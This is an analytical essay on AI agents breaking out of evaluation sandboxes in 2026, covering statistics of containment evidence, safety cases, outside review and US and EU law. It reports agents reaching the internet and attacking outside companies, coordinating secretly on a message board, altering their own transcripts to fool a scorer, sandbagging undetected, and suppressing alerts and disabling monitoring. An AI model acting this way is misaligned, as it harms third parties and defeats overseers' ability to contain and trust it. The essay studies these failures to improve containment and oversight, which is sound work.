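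Apart from OpenAI's brief stop on 5 July, these pauses came only after agents had attacked outsiders. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". OpenAI could have done that on 27 June, when stopping one evaluation would have been far less disruptive than the measures it took in August.

Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed or paused some of their work, but neither is stopping. A company that waits alone may lose ground to competitors. Anthropic says preventing such a race requires coordination between industry and government, and it wants a lawful, verifiable way for developers to slow down together.

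## What evidence would justify calling a test environment secure?

OpenAI had some evidence when it decided on 7 July that its test environment was safe enough to use again after a pause. Its staff had blocked the method that agents had used to take over the old package server, and its logs recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new one. But this was only evidence that a known route was closed, and an agent reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight.

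### Secure against what

Nobody can check whether an environment is "secure" until its operators say which model it has to contain, with which tools, for how long, and what kind of harm it has to prevent. Changing any of these can change the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. An agent that can install packages has a possible way out that an agent without network access doesn't have. OpenAI's agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. The claim should also give the number of agents, because 1,200 of OpenAI's agents together did things that one probably could not. AISI's virtual machines were secure in July if the harm to prevent was damage to AISI, but not if it was an attack on a stranger's software project.

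A claim precise enough to test might be that fewer than one run in 100,000 will affect anything outside the sandbox when one named model works alone for up to 12 hours, with a command line and no network access. An evaluator who doubles the hours or switches to a newer model needs new evidence.

Anthropic has published claims with limits of this kind, although they concern its models rather than its sandboxes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that conclusion covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and extends to later models only within a specified scope. Anyone reusing it for a new model must first show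 that the model falls within that scope.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each.

For a test environment, the smaller claims might be that the agent has no route out, that it can't create one, that someone will notice if it does, and that they will stop it before it does serious harm. Listing these claims separately makes it easier to see what is missing. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff noticed that agents were using the package server to get into the network but did not stop them, a failure that better detection would not have fixed.

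Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of this structure. Its section on misalignment (models acting in ways their developer does not want) rests on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes or their abilities changing suddenly as they grow.

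A critic can accept an argument's conclusion and still dispute one of its steps. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Criticism can also improve the argument. After reviewing the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

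Anthropic's report, however, is mostly about models, and it describes sandboxing in training and evaluations in about a page of an appendix. The plans that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August do concern test environments, but they list protections without including how often the companies expect them to fail.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit AI companies before there is much to verify. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. This concern is fair for AI risk in general, but containment should be easier to verify, because a tester can find out whether a sandbox can reach a public address without knowing anything about the model's goals.

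### What a clean record is worth

The most obvious evidence that a test environment is secure is a long series of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's July review is one guide to how long the series needs to be. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, Anthropic found six that ended in a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500.

Suppose an evaluator checks an environment with the same failure rate by making 1,000 runs. There is about a 96% chance that the evaluator will see no break-ins, even though the environment is just as dangerous.

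If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% shows that a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes roughly 3/*p* runs, or about 70,000 at Anthropic's rate. If *n* runs all pass, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of seeing a break-in at Anthropic's rate |
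|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 35% |
| 70,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 70 times the rate Anthropic found. Few evaluators have the money or time to do much better. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price 70,000 runs would cost nearly $12 million. Irregular usually has two or three days to run a few thousand simulations.

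These calculations also assume that the evaluator detects every break-in. If a monitor catches only half of them, the evaluator needs about 140,000 runs instead of 70,000. A clean result means little without the number of runs and an estimate of how many break-ins the search would miss. On 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is encouraging, but METR had not yet given either figure and promised a fuller update.

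### Runs that are not independent

The formula treats every run as a new trial with the same odds, but the runs in Anthropic's review involved different models and scenarios, so 1 in 23,500 is an average of risks that probably varied widely. Four of the six break-ins came from a single scenario, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic has not said how many times it ran that scenario. If the number was 400, the break-in rate there was 1%, more than 200 times the average.

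Clustering also makes the average less certain. If all six break-ins were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Counting the four related runs as one event leaves three incidents, and the interval for the rate of incidents runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Neither calculation includes the January incident, because this review missed the group of tests it belonged to.

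An evaluator who runs ten scenarios 100 times each has 1,000 runs but has sampled only ten scenarios. The repeated runs are good evidence about those ten but poor evidence about others. Even if none of the ten leads to a break-in, up to 26% of all similar scenarios could still lead to one.

The sums don't hold when agents communicate, because their trials are no longer independent. On OpenAI's message board, one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others. A thousand agents that share what they find are closer to one trial than to a thousand, and after a single clean trial the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. Earlier runs can also affect later ones. At AISI, agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left on GitHub, so the later runs had different odds of failure from the first.

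Counting runs is therefore a poor way to look for a fault that someone could find directly. An evaluator who tests whether the machines can reach the internet may find out in minutes, whereas 70,000 runs would probably reveal the fault but could still miss it.

### Routes and settings

A map of every path to the internet supports the claim that the operators haven't overlooked a way for the agent to get out. The map has to include every machine the agent can reach, because two of the four agents in Irregular's environments got online through practice machines, not through their own containers.

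A map of routes to the outside would have included OpenAI's package server if it marked every machine connected to both the agents and the internet as a possible exit. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws that made the exit usable. It would also have missed the message board, because the agents' messages to one another stayed inside OpenAI's network.

Checking the configuration before each evaluation shows only whether the environment matches its design. The check takes little effort and would very likely have prevented the Irregular incidents, but not OpenAI's July breach, in which the agents exploited flaws in software that was part of the design.

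The configuration can also change after the check. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut itself off from its target by giving the target a conflicting network address. In late June agents installed add-ons on OpenAI's package server that let them run commands there. Some of these exercises last more than a day, so an inspection at the start may be out of date well before the end.

### Letting the model try to get out

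Anthropic asks evaluators to carry out what it calls pre-engagement validation, in which the model about to be tested looks for weaknesses in its own sandbox before a series of runs. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants close human supervision throughout, no internet access and, ideally, a second sandbox around the first. It recommends testing the sandbox at length because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

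Having the model try to escape the sandbox before its test gives better evidence than a clean record, because no agent tried to escape in AISI's July tests. Using the same model that will take the test also means the evaluator doesn't have to assume that a sandbox which held last year's model will hold a more skilled one. Even a short trial can find a crude fault, as Mythos 5 reached the real internet within about 30 actions.

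A trial that finds nothing is harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents got online through the package server about five weeks after they first wrote a file to it. A few supervised agents working for a day or two might well have missed that route. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. If a model reports that it couldn't escape, evaluators have to consider whether it really tried.

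The second, outer sandbox can also hide a fault. If it blocks all outside traffic, a practice machine with an open connection will appear to be offline unless the evaluators check what the sandbox blocked.

### Showing that a task can be solved

The same validation includes confirming that every challenge is solvable in principle. An agent with an achievable task has less reason to look for a solution outside the sandbox, so this check supports a claim about the agent's motives, but it is not evidence that the sandbox is secure.

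It is much harder to prove that a task is impossible than to prove that it is solvable, which takes only one working solution. Some of the ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved may be very difficult rather than impossible. Evaluators can drop every task that nobody has solved, but they would lose some of the best measures of a more capable model. Designers can avoid this by building each task around a solution they already have. OpenAI says that at the scale of training, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every problem has its intended solution.

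A task can also become impossible partway through. The target of Anthropic's research model shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable. Both tasks might have passed a check beforehand. At AISI, Mythos 5 sometimes targeted outsiders even when it had everything it needed to solve the range. Solvable tasks make escape attempts less likely, but evaluators would be unwise to rely on them to prevent every attempt.

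### Alarms and the people who answer them

An evaluator who can't rule out an escape needs evidence that someone will notice it in time. Replaying old incidents through a new monitor provides some of that evidence, but the people who built the monitor knew what those incidents looked like, so it may still miss unfamiliar ones. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

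A small number of staged escapes provides only limited evidence that a monitor is reliable. If a monitor catches all of 20 staged escapes, and those escapes are a fair sample of real ones, it could still miss up to 14% of real escapes (at 95% confidence). Real agents may also choose methods that nobody thought to stage.

On 27 June the alarm worked, but staff let the run continue. A convincing test of an alarm would therefore have to include how the staff who receive it respond. OpenAI says it is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has the authority to pause or end the work. Outsiders could at least compare written rules like these with what the staff did.

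### Testing again after every change

All of this evidence describes an environment at one moment, and environments change. OpenAI wants companies to keep checking their "security invariants", properties that must always hold, such as that no sandbox can reach the internet. OpenAI's models would check these invariants by repeatedly trying to violate them.

OpenAI had only part of this in place when it described the plan in August. Existing security teams were making the first assessments, and OpenAI was still developing the tools for regular automated tests. It hoped to move towards more continuous testing by agents.

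The failure on 8 July is a good argument for the idea. OpenAI brought the rebuilt package server online early on 6 July, and an agent reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later. The agents found a new way out so quickly that a determined test of the server before the restart would have had a good chance of finding one too. OpenAI had fixed the flaws from the previous attack and confirmed that those methods no longer worked, but that confirmation was a much weaker test.

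Continuous testing finds breaches only of the properties that someone has written down. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, so it could have included a rule that agents must not be able to exchange messages. But people are unlikely to test for a problem they haven't recognised, and the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board. The testing agents also need their own containment, because their job is to find a way out. Anthropic's second sandbox and its instruction to stop and report would be sensible here too.

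Each change to the environment also restarts the count of clean runs. If an evaluator completes 70,000 clean runs and then replaces the package server, those runs are very good evidence only about the environment before the replacement.

### Records that an agent cannot change

Much of the evidence so far depends on transcripts, which evaluators use to count break-ins, test their monitors and work out what an agent intended. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the July attack, though all the changes they saw were small. But OpenAI wrote in its own account, published the same day, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

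OpenAI's answer is reassuring about the alterations OpenAI found, but it can't cover any that OpenAI missed. The outside investigators thought they had probably missed some too, because subtle changes are harder to detect. Many of the transcripts they received also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Neither account explains how the altered transcripts relate to the logs that OpenAI calls unaffected, so readers can't tell whether an automated monitor would have received a complete and accurate record of what happened.

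The agents made this easier to discover by writing openly about what they were doing. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. Evaluators can't count on future models being so open. Anthropic disclosed in August that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. The company works hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning, and it has since added technical measures to make the mistake less likely.

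A separate record kept outside the agent's reach is stronger evidence than a transcript. Network equipment beyond the sandbox can log a connection whether or not the transcript mentions it, and a mismatch between the two is a warning. But the record has to stay separate. On 19 July, agents gained access to tokens for the services that managed OpenAI's stored secrets and access permissions, and that kind of access could let them reach the record too.

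### Outside review

Outside reviewers can question assumptions that a developer's own staff have stopped noticing, but their conclusions apply only to what they were allowed to examine. Wijk and colleagues produced the most detailed independent account of the July attack. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its planned repairs, so their work is not evidence that OpenAI's current environments are secure. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

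METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report comes closer to judging a safety case. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had persuaded them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

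They did not find good evidence that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A clean record from a test environment has the same weakness, because finding no break-ins is only mildly reassuring if nobody knows how often a search would find one.

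Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also temporary. An evaluator who considers a sandbox safe because the current model isn't skilled enough to escape has to reassess the sandbox with every new model.

The review was fairly light. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions.

Giving an evaluator deeper access can leave the public with less evidence to examine. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know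 the evidence exists but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Another reason for operators of test environments to keep details secret is that a full description of the routes out of a sandbox would help an attacker, which might be the next agent tested there. OpenAI's agents had read the ExploitGym paper and planned around the scoring it described. A published safety case would therefore have to omit some of its most important evidence, and someone outside the company would need to see what was omitted.

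## Who checks test environments, and what does the law require?

Outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's assurance that its test environment is secure. METR has examined evidence from inside OpenAI and has an agreement to do the same at Anthropic, but both companies invited it and agreed on the terms beforehand. State attorneys general can demand documents without an invitation, but they made their demands about the July attack only after agents had broken into another company. The main laws on advanced AI mostly cover the release of a model and include little about how a developer must contain it during tests.

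### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to six days. The last visit came after they told OpenAI that their records were incomplete, so they had some influence over what they saw.

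OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 27 June fell within that period, but OpenAI's response to it was out of scope, so the investigators could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

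METR took no fee. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

### Eight weeks at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, is more generous. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

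The wider access was useful before the investigation had properly begun, because Anthropic's staff found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. If the terms had limited access to dates around the known incidents, as OpenAI's did, the staff might never have looked at those transcripts.

The original eight weeks would have ended in early November, and a month later METR had still published no findings on the incidents. In the meantime, Anthropic widened METR's access again. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers now have employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

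### Is an invited investigation independent?

These investigations are arguably not independent, because the company decides whether they happen at all. In OpenAI's case, the company also decided which weeks the investigation covered and what the public could read. METR says its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", so a harsh report could mean it isn't invited back.

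METR's new position inside Anthropic gives it more access, but according to Abdullahi it also raises questions about independent oversight and transparency. METR may have to keep much of what it sees there confidential.

The field also relies heavily on one organisation, METR, which has investigated OpenAI and has an agreement with Anthropic. AISI has also chosen METR to review the incident there. However, METR runs evaluations itself and has adopted sandboxes that AISI built.

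The investigators at OpenAI accepted the terms because they thought bringing in outside researchers early was very valuable, and because they did not want to discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while OpenAI was still working out what had happened.

Those are good reasons to accept a limited investigation, and the result was hardly favorable to OpenAI. The greater weakness is that the agreement did not cover OpenAI's own decisions and repairs.

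Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an evaluator that holds confidential transcripts from several developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

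A subpoena legally requires a company to hand over evidence. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California served its own on 30 September and later complained that OpenAI had replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted letters.

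### California's SB 53 and its sister laws

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. The biggest of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company uses outside evaluators.

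The law covers unreleased models, but each developer writes its own rules. SB 53 doesn't specify what a sandbox must withstand or who must check it. It also places no duties on outside evaluators such as Irregular, unless they train large models. Publishing a framework doesn't prevent disputes, either. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers an early case, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex and the company denied it.

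The duty to report incidents is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No such harm occurred in July.

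The fourth category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet each condition individually but doubted that it met them all together, and they considered the last the hardest to satisfy.

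They wrote in July, before anyone had published details of what the agents did. The case for deception is stronger now, because outside investigators found that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. Anthropic's four incidents seem even less likely to meet the definition, since Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. A model can therefore break into several real organisations during a test without its developer having to report it to the state.

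A mandatory report needs little more than the date and a short summary. California would not have learned about the message board or the missed warnings from a report that brief.

### The EU's rules and the American framework

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect the models and their infrastructure. Providers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. As written, these requirements come closer than SB 53 to a duty to run tests safely.

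However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which are tests that someone deliberately runs outside a simulated environment. A sealed exercise that reached a real company by mistake probably wouldn't count as a real-world test. AISI's July runs, with their open connection, look more like one, but AISI is a British government body and doesn't sell models in the EU.

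A voluntary code of practice fills some of the gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models in most cases, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The developer remains responsible even when outside evaluators test a model. Arnold and Llerena suggest that American officials could learn about incidents from these reports, because the Act lets the EU share confidential reports with other countries under an agreement.

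In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By then a developer has normally run many of its own tests. The internal model behind most of the July attack would not have reached that stage, since OpenAI never planned to release it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice. But even a strict licence to release a model would not control what its developer does with it beforehand. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it sets any requirements for outside evaluators or requires reports of incidents during tests.

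### Compulsory reports and the power to investigate

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, wants governments to require reports of serious incidents and to have the power to investigate them. Mackenzie Arnold, its head of US policy, who co-wrote the July article, said in August that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", according to LawAI (2026). The group also wants governments to see more of how companies use their models internally.

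Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an incident on what officials could learn from it. Developers would have to report an unexpected event, a sign of advanced hacking ability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt and nobody could yet prove deception. This seems clearly better than the present rule, under which a developer may need to finish a long investigation before knowing whether it must report anything. The proposed rule would probably have covered all the main incidents of summer 2026.

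Compulsory reporting could discourage companies from looking for problems. If a duty to report begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company can avoid the duty by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for assessments. They would also keep trade secrets confidential, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and allow a short notice first and details later.

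*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a federal proposal called the FRONTIER Act, points out that reports of escapes can fall because developers have trained models to stop trying or because models have learned to try only when nobody is watching. The author still supports mandatory reporting. But the proposal's emergency powers and audit standards apply only to catastrophic risks, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, so they would not have applied to the July attack.

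On 24 August, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Out of Bounds*, a paper on how the US government should respond to containment failures. Observatorio Global UDLAP's digest of the paper, also titled *Out of Bounds*, ends with a call for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during tests and stronger evaluation requirements.

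A containment standard could prevent failures that reporting rules only reveal afterward, but it would be harder to write. A list of approved sandbox types could be out of date by the next model. A requirement that developers show their sandbox can contain the specific model being tested would last longer, but the government would need someone who can judge the evidence.

On the day the paper appeared, CSIS and LawAI held an event where a panel discussed how to prevent abuse of a reporting system and whether to offer liability safe harbours, according to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. It could make developers more willing to report, but it would also protect careless ones if the conditions were too easy to meet.

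### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models from running and cut off access to them. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, audit whether it had complied, and subpoena testimony and documents. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

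That would have been useful at OpenAI, which took until 29 July to find and stop one version of its internal research model. But the bill might not apply to a case like this, because the July attack began in a structured test. In the text that Lieu's office published, a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario contains the same exclusion.

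OpenAI could rely on that exclusion, and the government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents left it. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as testing in a controlled environment, which helps the government's argument. Congress would do better to settle the point than to leave it to a court during an emergency.

Internal models raise a similar difficulty. The bill covers companies that make "such technology" available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI easily meets this test for its products, but the wording, read literally, might leave out a research model that has no customers and brings in no revenue. A firm such as Irregular would probably fall outside the bill too, unless it earned that much.

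These gaps may be due to timing. The published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face revealed the break-in, so it was probably written for products that malfunction in use. If the exclusion were removed entirely, developers would have to report an enormous number of harmless cases, because they run tests to provoke bad behaviour. A narrower exclusion could cover only tests whose effects stay inside the intended boundary.

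### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and broke its own internal policies.

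According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27. That leaves more than 50 incidents that outsiders can't assess. Some may be trivial, but if the figures are right, they are a strong argument for compulsory reporting.

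OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

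Agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also attacked real companies during tests, which supports OpenAI's point. But none of those developers is known to have received a warning like the one on 27 June and let the run continue.

Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That conflicts with OpenAI's July statement that its own security team had discovered the activity.

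The suit relies on two general California laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The front page of the complaint doesn't list SB 53, but a claim of unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices could matter more than the penalties.

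### What the suit could decide about careful testing

The standard of care is how careful a reasonable person or company would have been in the same position. It is part of negligence law, and neither of the laws on the complaint's front page is a negligence law. The court could therefore rule for California without specifying what a careful tester must do.

Courts deciding a public nuisance claim generally ask whether the interference was substantial and unreasonable. To answer that, a judge might still have to consider whether it was reasonable to connect a package server to both the agents and the internet, to run the tests without the monitors OpenAI used elsewhere, and to restart the tests on 7 July. Evidence of what other developers did would help OpenAI, but common practice doesn't prove reasonable care, because a whole industry can be careless.

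California may find it hard to show substantial interference with the public's rights. Hugging Face found that agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua. That damage is serious for those customers but limited for a claim about danger to the public. Bonta points to the risk of worse attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to other systems, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

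The claim that OpenAI misled the public is more straightforward, since the court can compare the company's statements with its records. But the claim depends on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had promised nothing about its sandboxes would be less at risk. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, which is the effect METR's investigators were trying to avoid.

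Even a clear win would have limited legal force at first, because a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. An appeal could produce a binding precedent, but that would probably take years. The parties might also settle, and OpenAI could accept detailed rules for its test environments without admitting wrongdoing. Those rules would bind only OpenAI, but a court could enforce them, and they would give other developers a written example of what California considers careful testing.
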